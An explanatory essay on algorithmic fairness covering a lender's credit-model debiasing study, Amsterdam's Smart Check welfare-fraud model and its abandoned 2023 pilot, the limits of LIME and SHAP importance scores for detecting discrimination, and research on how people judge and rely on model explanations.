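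The study measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. It measures equality partly by the disparate-impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by another's, so 1 means equal rates. The disadvantaged group was defined by ethnicity and social position.

| | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
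|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
| After reweighing | 1.1 points lower than before | 0.85 |

The readable model was less unequal than the neural network, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for readable models, but it was also less accurate, a loss she says is often avoidable. It still approved the disadvantaged subgroup at only 67% of the rate of the better-off group. Among people who would have repaid, members of the subgroup were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved. The model did not use any sensitive attributes, so other inputs must have served as proxies or reflected real differences in circumstances. Amsterdam also found bias in the readable model it chose for screening welfare applications.

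Changing how the models were trained raised the ratio more than choosing the readable model did. Switching from the neural network to logistic regression raised it only from 0.58 to 0.67, while reweighing and adversarial debiasing each brought it to about 0.85. Reweighing gives some past cases more influence during training, typically so that group membership and repayment are no longer correlated in the weighted data. A disadvantaged borrower who repaid, for example, might count as more than one case. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct.

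These results come from one lender's data, so they cannot establish how often this would happen elsewhere. They don't contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan, because their theorem does not cover models like logistic regression, and the neural network was not trained to favour equity. They are, however, evidence against treating the choice between readable and unreadable models as the main decision about fairness. Both corrections worked without anyone explaining an individual refusal, but the developer had to know which past applicants belonged to the disadvantaged group.

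## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: open, explainable and still biased

Reweighing narrowed the gap between groups in Alcarva's loan data, but only on past applications. Amsterdam applied the same kind of correction to a readable model, called Smart Check, and used it on people applying for welfare. The city began designing the model in 2019, gave outsiders the code, and tested for bias before and during live use. It abandoned the model in November 2023, when it was flagging too many people and the bias had come back in a different form.

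In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government used an algorithm to profile parents and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud.

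### Fifteen inputs and a curve for each

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy".

The city chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model that people can read one input at a time. This fitted its general policy. In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam wrote that "understandability is often key for preventing discriminating effects". In InterpretML, the software package that includes EBMs, the method they build on is credited to Yin Lou, Rich Caruana, Johannes Gehrke and Giles Hooker.

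An EBM learns a separate curve for each input, which gives the number of points that each possible value adds or subtracts. To score an applicant, the model reads one number off each curve, adds them all to a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)))

Here x₁ might be the number of addresses and f₁ the curve for addresses. All the curves start flat. Training cycles through the inputs, and for each one it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only that input, and adds a fraction of the tree to the input's curve. After thousands of these steps, the curves can take almost any shape. An EBM can also include charts for pairs of inputs, though these are harder to read.

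Smart Check sent everyone who scored above 0.56 for further investigation. An applicant with invented numbers shows how this works.

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Constant | −0.4 |
| Four registered addresses | +0.5 |
| Assets | +0.3 |
| Earlier benefits | −0.1 |
| The other 12 inputs together | 0.0 |
| Total | 0.3 |

A total of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.57, just over the threshold. Suppose a clerk entered two of the addresses by mistake, and the correct entry is worth no points. The total then falls to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, so the mistake caused the flag. Glenn Rodríguez could not prove that a mistake on his COMPAS form had caused his result.

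The curves are much less useful for finding bias between groups. Nationality was not an input, so it has no curve. The curve for addresses shows that having more addresses raises the score, but not whether migrants have more addresses or whether the extra flags are mistakes.

### What the city disclosed, and to whom

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. After the council commented, they reduced the number of inputs and removed age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications are fraudulent.

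In January 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request for the code and documents. It had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, but Amsterdam complied at once. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for eight ways of dividing applicants, such as by sex, citizenship and parenthood, on three datasets, before and after the city corrected the model.

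### The share of each group wrongly flagged

The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same percentage of all the people in each group. Officials reasoned that investigating people without cause harms them, and that this harm should be spread evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, because they thought it had more to do with the model's efficiency than with its effect on vulnerable groups.

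The choice was also practical, as the City of Amsterdam mentions in its handbook, because the measure requires only the size of each group and the outcomes for people the model flagged. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people had done nothing wrong, which is usually unknown because nobody investigates them. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, warns that false positive and false negative rates can't be reliably estimated from such data without further assumptions.

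Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

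The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate. The second and fourth rows of the table are based on the same wrongly flagged people, so dividing one by the other gives the share of each group who did not warrant investigation. That share is 53 percent for Dutch applicants (13.70/25.86) and 40 percent for non-Dutch applicants (17.68/43.88). The base rates, meaning the shares who did warrant investigation, are therefore about 47 and 60 percent.

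These rates are far too high for ordinary applicants, of whom caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent. They fit the data the city used for training and testing, in which more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". However, Lighthouse Reports does not say beside the figures which dataset they come from, and the ratio between the groups on the city's measure (1.29) also matches the "30 percent" it reports for a later trial on recent applications. Whichever dataset was used, the table is a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

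The city's measure leaves out how likely an applicant who did not warrant investigation was to be flagged. Suppose the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.70 percent, the same as for Dutch applicants. At these base rates, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch one. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned this kind of gap, between people in different groups who should not have been flagged.

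### Reweighting the training data

In 2022 the city ran the original model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few governments do before introducing such a system, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

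To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases by nationality. Among those labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. A standard way to set such weights is to divide the number of cases there would be if nationality and label were unrelated by the number there are. With invented figures for 100 people in each group:

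| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data half of each group is investigation-worthy, so the model gains less from any input that merely stands in for nationality.

This worked in testing. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and according to the city's internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. When base rates differ, the formula behind the COMPAS dispute rules out equality on every measure, but not an improvement on two at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

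The original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the correction by reweighting widened that gap. The city had not tested for bias against parents and did not notice.

### The pilot of 2023

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time a flag had consequences, but employees still made the decisions. According to *Researchworthiness*, the official entry on Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application warranted investigation, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

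The results were bad on both of the city's criteria. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first trial. Investigations increased, though the project was supposed to reduce them. The model's flags were hardly more likely than caseworkers' flags to uncover a problem. Accounts differ on whether anyone could compare the model with caseworkers directly. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot.

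Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the bias might have reversed

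The extra investigations probably happened because the model's scores were too high. The city trained the model on people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, so cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating, that only 7 percent of new applications are, and that each kind of case otherwise looks the same in both groups. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Among new applicants, those odds must be multiplied by 7/93, which gives about 0.1, or a chance of roughly 9 percent. To flag only people with at least a 56 percent chance of being worth investigating, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

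The true rate is unknown because 7 percent is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but the direction of the error is clear. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, which it considers easy to fix. A higher threshold would have spared many people an investigation. But a low threshold produces too many flags in every group, so it does not by itself explain why the gaps between groups changed direction.

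Biased labels could explain the first model's behaviour. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, and if investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would have learned to do the same. Weerts also suggests that people whose first language is not Dutch may make more honest mistakes on forms, which a model trained on a loose definition of fraud will treat as suspicious. The city's handbook includes a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. The first question on the branch that leads to the city's measure is whether the labels can be trusted, and according to the handbook, they can be for most datasets.

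Labels also affect the tests, because investigators decide which flags count as wrong. If they clear women and Dutch applicants more readily than others with similar files, those groups will appear more often among the wrongly flagged, whether caseworkers or the algorithm flagged them. This would fit both the caseworkers' record and the pilot, but not the first trial, where experts also judged the flags but the pattern was the opposite. The totals that the city released are not enough to show whether this happened.

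Overcorrection could explain the reversal on nationality, since reweighting pushed the model in that direction. But the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city did not reweight by sex. Both reversals may have happened because the 2023 applicants differed from earlier ones. This kind of distribution shift has also made previously fair medical AI systems unfair.

Chance could also plausibly explain the gap. The 22 percent figure comes without a margin of error. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, it would arise about one time in thirty. Checking several groups also makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance. Data professionals in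 the Dutch public sector told Weerts that they lacked guidance on this problem.

Critics also fault the city for correcting bias on only one measure and for only one characteristic. This explains why nobody at the city noticed the effect on parents, but it doesn't explain the model's failure in the pilot, which was on the measure the city had chosen.

The unrepresentative training data most likely caused the excess flags, and the reversal most likely came from some mixture of chance and a change in applicants or in how staff judged them. Nobody could have identified any of these causes from the model's 15 curves.

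### What openness achieved

Openness is a large part of why people know that Smart Check was unfair, though it did not make the system fair. The city found the bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and the journalists confirmed it the same way and also found the effect on parents. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French benefits agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, observes that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of public systems in use.

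The audit still depended on the city's honesty, because officials ran every test on applicants' data. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of altered numbers, and its results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from the published ones by more than rounding could explain, though they led to the same conclusions.

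The city is less candid in the Algorithm Register. The entry for Smart Check was last edited in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the pilot. It lists the system as out of use but gives no results from the pilot, and it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do. A resident who relied on the entry would be misled about how the model performed.

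The readable model might have been more useful in court than in testing. Under Dutch law, a practice that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it is a suitable and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Weerts argues that this is difficult or impossible to show for a complex model, because nobody can explain why the part that causes the disparity is relevant and indispensable. With an EBM, an official could at least identify the input responsible and defend or remove it. This is a good argument for explainability, but it applies only after someone has found a disparity.

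### Whether the city should have tried

Some of the people who built Smart Check regret how it ended. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that when the city stopped, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials. This is a strong objection to seeing stopping as the neutral choice. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times as of June 2025. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, nevertheless rules out using AI to evaluate applicants again.

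Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect. More fundamentally, he objected to judging people by data about others' past behaviour, a problem no correction would remove. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory too, and said her group had always maintained this.

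Later research suggests that the council's distrust was not unique to Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, which Mengchen Dong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications*. Participants chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human to decide on benefits and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to choose the AI than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

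The surveys posed hypothetical choices about granting benefits, in countries with different welfare systems, so they are only indirect evidence about a Dutch screening tool. They are still relevant to procedural fairness. Telling some participants that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. Many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI were just as fast and accurate, which suggests that Amsterdam might have faced opposition even if its pilot had succeeded.

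## Feature-importance scores as a test for discrimination

Amsterdam's officials could read Smart Check's 15 curves because they had chosen a model that people can read. Many models can't be read this way, so auditors who want to know whether one relies on race or sex often run LIME or SHAP on it. They suspect discrimination if the protected attribute gets a high importance score, and may conclude that the model is fair if the score is near zero.

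That second conclusion assumes fairness through unawareness, the idea that a decision is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. Deck and colleagues identified seven types of claims in their survey, one of which is that explanations can report on fairness, and found that several claims of this type relied on this idea. Some articles even treated a low importance score for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity.

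### How LIME and SHAP calculate the scores

LIME explains one prediction at a time by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which for a model that classifies texts has four steps:

1. Create many variants of the text by deleting words at random.
2. Run the model on each variant and record its output.
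3. Give the most weight to the variants that are most like the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results, using only a limited number of words.

The weights in the small model are the importance scores. For a loan application, the variants have altered incomes or debts instead of missing words. The small model only has to match the original model near the case being explained, but it may fail even there if the original's output changes in complicated ways.

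LIME can reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 percent of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that the model relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

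SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's prediction and the average prediction. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order.

Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a steady job and savings. Half of all applicants have a steady job and half have savings, independently of each other, so the approval rate is 25 percent. For an applicant who has both, revealing the job first raises the expected chance of approval from 25 to 50 percent, and then revealing the savings raises it to 100. In the other order, savings add 25 points and the job adds 50. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 37.5 points, and together they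 account for the 75-point gap between this applicant's chance of approval and the average.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for additive feature-importance scores. The scores must add up to the model's output, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. None of these conditions concerns differences between groups of people.

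The exact calculation is slow when there are many inputs, so SHAP software usually approximates it, often by assuming that the inputs are independent of each other. For a linear model, this assumption gives a simple formula:

SHAP score = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

### Why the scores can mislead in both directions

A hypothetical lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Its model starts everyone at 50 points, adds 20 for an unbroken employment record, and gives sex a weight of zero. The lender approves anyone with at least 60 points. Seventy of the men and 40 of the women have an unbroken record, so that input averages 0.55 if an unbroken record is coded as 1 and a broken one as 0.

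An unbroken employment record gets a SHAP score of 20 × (1 − 0.55) = +9, and a broken one gets 20 × (0 − 0.55) = −11. Sex gets a score of zero for every applicant because its weight is zero. Yet the lender approves 70 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. An auditor who checked only the score for sex would miss that the employment record is acting as a proxy for sex.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the two groups are equally creditworthy, but a second lender uses a credit score that is 10 points too low for everyone in group B.

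| True score | Applicants in each group | Recorded score in group A | Recorded score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 30 | 75 | 65 |
| 65 | 30 | 65 | 55 |
| 55 | 40 | 55 | 45 |

If the lender approves everyone with a recorded score of at least 60, it approves 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. If it first adds 10 points for applicants in group B, it approves 60 percent of both groups. Group membership then has a SHAP score of +5 for everyone in group B and −5 for everyone in group A. The recorded score shifts the total by 8.4 points on average, so group membership accounts for more than a third of the total importance. An auditor who treats a high importance score for group membership as evidence of bias would therefore object to the adjustment that corrected the bias.

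Deck and colleagues give a realistic case of this kind. Some college applicants can afford training and repeat attempts at standardised tests, so the same test score may predict different college results for different groups. Using group membership may then make predictions fairer. The law may still forbid a lender or college to use group membership, and a high importance score would correctly show that it had been used. But the importance score would not show that the outcomes were unequal.

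One possible remedy is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between inputs. For the first lender, it would give sex a score of +1.5 for men and −1.5 for women, because knowing an applicant's sex helps to predict their employment record. These scores would alert the auditor, but they would also assign importance to an input that the model does not use.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which even this version misses a dependence on group membership. A model's output equals an input that is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. People with −2 or 2 belong to one group, and people with −1 or 1 to the other. The average output is zero in both groups, so group membership gets a score of zero for everyone. But if a lender approved applicants with outputs above 1.5, it would approve half of the first group and nobody in the second.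 Applying SHAP to the approvals instead of the outputs would reveal this gap, as would counting the approvals in each group.

Correlated inputs can also make the scores unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a proxy for a protected attribute that is closely correlated with an unobjectionable input and about equally important. SHAP can then rank either one higher, depending on the random numbers used in training, so auditing a single model is as unreliable as flipping a coin. With three protected attributes, each with its own unstable proxy, the chance of getting all three right is one in eight. The paper recommends training many models and combining their scores. The combined scores describe the training method more consistently, but only one of the models is used to judge applicants, and it may rely on the proxy more than the others do.

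### How well the tools detect bias

*Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) checked four explanation tools against nine requirements, using models trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data. The tools were LIME, IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit, the importance scores of a random forest, and the weights of a logistic regression. All four identified influential inputs. None let users mark an input as sensitive and examine its effect on performance, and none detected problems in data preparation. Only IBM's toolkit included a fairness measure for the model as a whole.

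The researchers recorded only whether a tool had a feature, not how well it worked. They also contradict themselves about LIME, saying in the text that it cannot detect biased data but crediting it in their table with revealing imbalanced data. Still, their logistic regression shows how scores can mislead. Being under 25 and being African American counted most towards a high-risk label. That looks like direct evidence of racial bias, but the model used the same crude age bands as ProPublica's regression, so it too may have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

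Wang and colleagues could test whether importance scores detect bias, because swapping group words in online comments gave them a direct measure of it. Their results depended heavily on technical choices. For example, many explanation methods produce a long list of numbers for each word, which the software has to combine into one. Using the overall size of the numbers worked much better than averaging them. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of determining whether a word pushed the prediction up or down, which an average has to capture.

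Occlusion, which deletes a word and records how the prediction changes, was also among the best methods. It is very similar to the swap test, except that it deletes a word instead of replacing it, so its success may be stronger evidence for experimenting on a model than for explaining one. The researchers also found that how faithfully a method described the model did not determine how well it detected bias.

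Explanations did work better than asking a language model whether its predictions were biased. When asked whether 4,000 of its own predictions relied on bias or stereotypes, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86. Swapping the group words changed the flagged predictions by an average of less than 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better. The predictions it flagged changed by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest, so newer models might do as well as explanations.

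These successes concern individual predictions. When Wang and colleagues tried to predict which models would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates, no explanation-based score did better than chance. Neither did measuring fairness on a separate sample of comments, so the problem is not limited to explanations. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that fairness measures on small groups often flag differences that are just noise, and recommends formal statistical tests that account for each group's size.

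Deck and colleagues also cite several studies showing that people can make such explanations look innocent when the model is unfair.

### When explanations are worse for some groups

Even an honest explanation may be more accurate for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this accuracy by fidelity, or how closely the predictions of the simple model behind an explanation match those of the original model. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on data about income, law students, hospital patients and reoffending, then explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate a whole model at once.

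The gaps varied widely. When LIME explained a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, its fidelity was 21.4 percentage points below average for the racial group with the worst explanations. For the network that predicted reoffending, the shortfall was only 0.9 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always a minority. Training LIME to concentrate on the cases it got wrong narrowed some of the gaps but did not eliminate them.

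SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs, because its scores add up to the model's output by definition. The total is right for everyone, even if the way it is divided among the inputs is misleading. Gaps appeared when the researchers restricted SHAP to fewer inputs, which makes explanations shorter and often more useful.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that an imitation's gap in approval rates differs from the real gap by exactly the difference between its average errors in the two groups. Suppose a black box approves 70 percent of men and 40 percent of women, while its imitation approves 65 percent of men and 50 percent of women. The imitation's average error is −5 points for men and +10 for women, a difference of 15. An auditor who studied only the imitation would see a gap of 15 points instead of 30.

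*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) also found inequalities in explanations of language models. The researchers applied six explanation methods to five models and used seven measures of how faithful, stable and simple the explanations were. Many of the texts came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". In 72.4 percent of 5,040 comparisons, the quality of the explanations differed significantly between male and female texts. In 54.8 percent, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which they call considerable but statisticians usually call small.

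These percentages probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary uses. In two of the four datasets, the model's task was to identify the gender in a sentence, which forces it to rely on gendered words. Differences were less common in the COMPAS records, the data closest to a real decision. But they also appeared in models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs, so biased training text cannot be the only cause.

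Dhaini and colleagues describe how such a difference could do harm. A medical system gives the same wrong diagnosis to a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The system's explanation for the woman reveals the mistake to her doctor, but its explanation for the man makes the diagnosis look plausible, so only the woman gets the right treatment.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers more than 300 publications, treats the fairness of explanations as a separate problem from the fairness of decisions. Its basic requirement is that people who are alike in all relevant respects should receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their protected attributes. A lender would violate this requirement by approving two similar applicants but counting debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. The survey concludes that post-hoc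 methods cannot certify that a model meets the requirement. It adds that equal scores would not guarantee that every group could understand and act on them, and that no existing measure tests whether they can.

This standard can conflict with fair outcomes. For example, suppose two applicants to the second lender both have a true score of 65. The recorded score contributes +6 points and group membership −5 for the applicant in group A, compared with −4 and +5 for the applicant in group B. Both end up one point above average and get a loan, but their explanations differ because the lender corrected a faulty measurement. Under the survey's requirement, this reasoning would be unfair, although it treats two equally creditworthy people alike.

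### Using the scores to find a cause

Newer methods often ignore the protected attribute's score and look for other signs of unequal treatment. Mougan and colleagues train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict each person's group from the SHAP scores of all the other inputs. If the inspector does no better than chance, the explanations give no sign that the model being tested treats the groups differently. For the first lender, the inspector would have an AUC of 0.65 (chance is 0.5), because men more often get +9 for their employment record and women more often get −11.

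Since SHAP scores add up to the model's output, groups with identical distributions of scores must also have identical distributions of outputs, but groups with identical distributions of outputs can have different distributions of scores. For example, a lender that adds points for savings and for years in a job may give two groups the same totals, even if one group earns most of its points from savings and the other from years in a job. Ferrara, who co-wrote the paper, argues that a model can apply different and biased reasoning to groups even when their outcomes are equal.

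In this example, however, the lender applies the same formula to everyone, and only the applicants' circumstances differ. A linear model's SHAP scores are its inputs on a different scale, so the inspector responds to any difference between groups in an input the model uses. Few real models would pass such a strict test.

Another approach is to explain the disparity instead of individual predictions. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) builds on work by Pelegrina and Siraj, who used Shapley values to divide a model's true and false positive rates among its inputs. The paper extends the method to also assign contributions to the categories of a protected attribute. This comes closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it does not explain why the groups' circumstances differ.

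Causal methods try to answer that. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) presents a method that looks for factors behind a disparity within particular subgroups. In one dataset it produced five explanations, and none of the factors had a significant effect on the population as a whole, so a broader analysis could have missed them. But in one comparison, only one of its five explanations matched the best ones found by an exhaustive search. Deck and colleagues also warn that causal methods require strong assumptions. Some critics doubt that it makes sense to imagine changing a person's sex while keeping everything else the same.

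Counterfactual explanations can reveal another kind of inequality. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) compares how much members of different groups would have to change to get a favourable decision. The method links real records that differ by small, feasible steps, excludes impossible changes such as a different race, and searches for routes from refusal to approval. It could show, for example, that rejected women would need another $10,000 of income and rejected men only $2,000, a difference that an auditor would miss by comparing only approval rates if these were the same for both groups.

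LIME and SHAP are easiest to defend when auditors use them after an outcome test. For the first lender, auditors find the 30-point gap by counting approvals, then use SHAP to trace it to the employment record. The lender can investigate whether an interrupted record predicts default or mostly reflects time spent raising children, change the rule if necessary, and count approvals again.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for combining the two kinds of test. Dimanov and colleagues had found that training a model to give sensitive inputs low importance could make it less fair. Wang and colleagues used a similar penalty and narrowed several gaps. They attribute the different result to setting the penalty's strength using direct measures of fairness as well as accuracy, whereas Dimanov and colleagues had used accuracy alone.

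## What people do when they are shown explanations

Supporters of explainable AI hope that an explanation beside each recommendation will help loan officers and recruiters catch the unfair ones. These people usually see one recommendation at a time and have a few minutes to accept or override it, while an auditor can spend weeks tracing the cause of a gap between groups.

For this to work, people must override wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and explanations must increase that difference. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

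| | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones overridden | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 6 | 78 |
| An explanation that arouses general suspicion | 16 | 12 | 76 |
| An explanation that exposes mistakes | 4 | 12 | 88 |

General suspicion leads the officer to catch twice as many mistakes but also to reject twice as many good recommendations, which makes the final decisions worse. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) define appropriate reliance as following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. They note that earlier research on explanations and fairness had mostly measured whether people perceived a system as fair, rather than whether they relied on it appropriately.

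### What makes a system look unfair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied how the style of an explanation affects these perceptions. They trained a simple model on the Broward County records that ProPublica had published, with race as one of the inputs. Each of 160 online workers then saw six defendants, the model's prediction for each, and one of four kinds of explanation:

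- the weight of every input in the model
- the percentage of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to this defendant's details that would have reversed the prediction
- the number of past defendants with identical details, and the percentage of them who had the predicted outcome

The workers rated how fairly the software had made the prediction on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of them judged a model retrained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. Each worker saw six defendants, including two for whom the original model would have predicted the opposite if their race had been different.

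On average, workers rated the adjusted model as fairer and the race-dependent predictions as less fair. They distinguished the race-dependent predictions more sharply when the explanation was about the individual defendant. The most effective explanation was an explicit statement that the prediction would have been reversed if the defendant were of a different race, but only workers who already objected to using race gave lower ratings in response. A third of the workers thought using race was fair or had no view.

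The evidence for that last result is thin. Each combination of model and explanation had only about 20 workers, and the pattern became statistically significant only after the researchers added workers' opinions about race to the analysis. The race-dependent predictions also had an average confidence of only 52 percent, so some workers may have objected to the uncertainty. One complained that only slightly more than half of 22 identical defendants had reoffended. Because nobody made a decision after seeing an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether a low rating would have led someone to override the prediction, or whether the override would have been correct.

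Perceptions of fairness can also differ from outcomes. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical background, about a hypothetical cancer detection system. In one version, a model trained only on patients of race A is 88 percent accurate and a model trained only on patients of race B is 78 percent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one with 88 percent accuracy for both groups, one with 83 percent for both, and one that kept 88 percent for race A and 78 percent for race B.

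When participants saw unequal starting figures like these, they gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the difference. They usually rated it above even the system with 88 percent accuracy for both races, though the evidence for that comparison was weaker. The equal system would help patients of race B without harming patients of race A. Tong and colleagues think people treated the starting figures as a reference point. When the more accurate group also had much more training data, the preference for keeping the gap was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because participants then blamed the gap on data collection.

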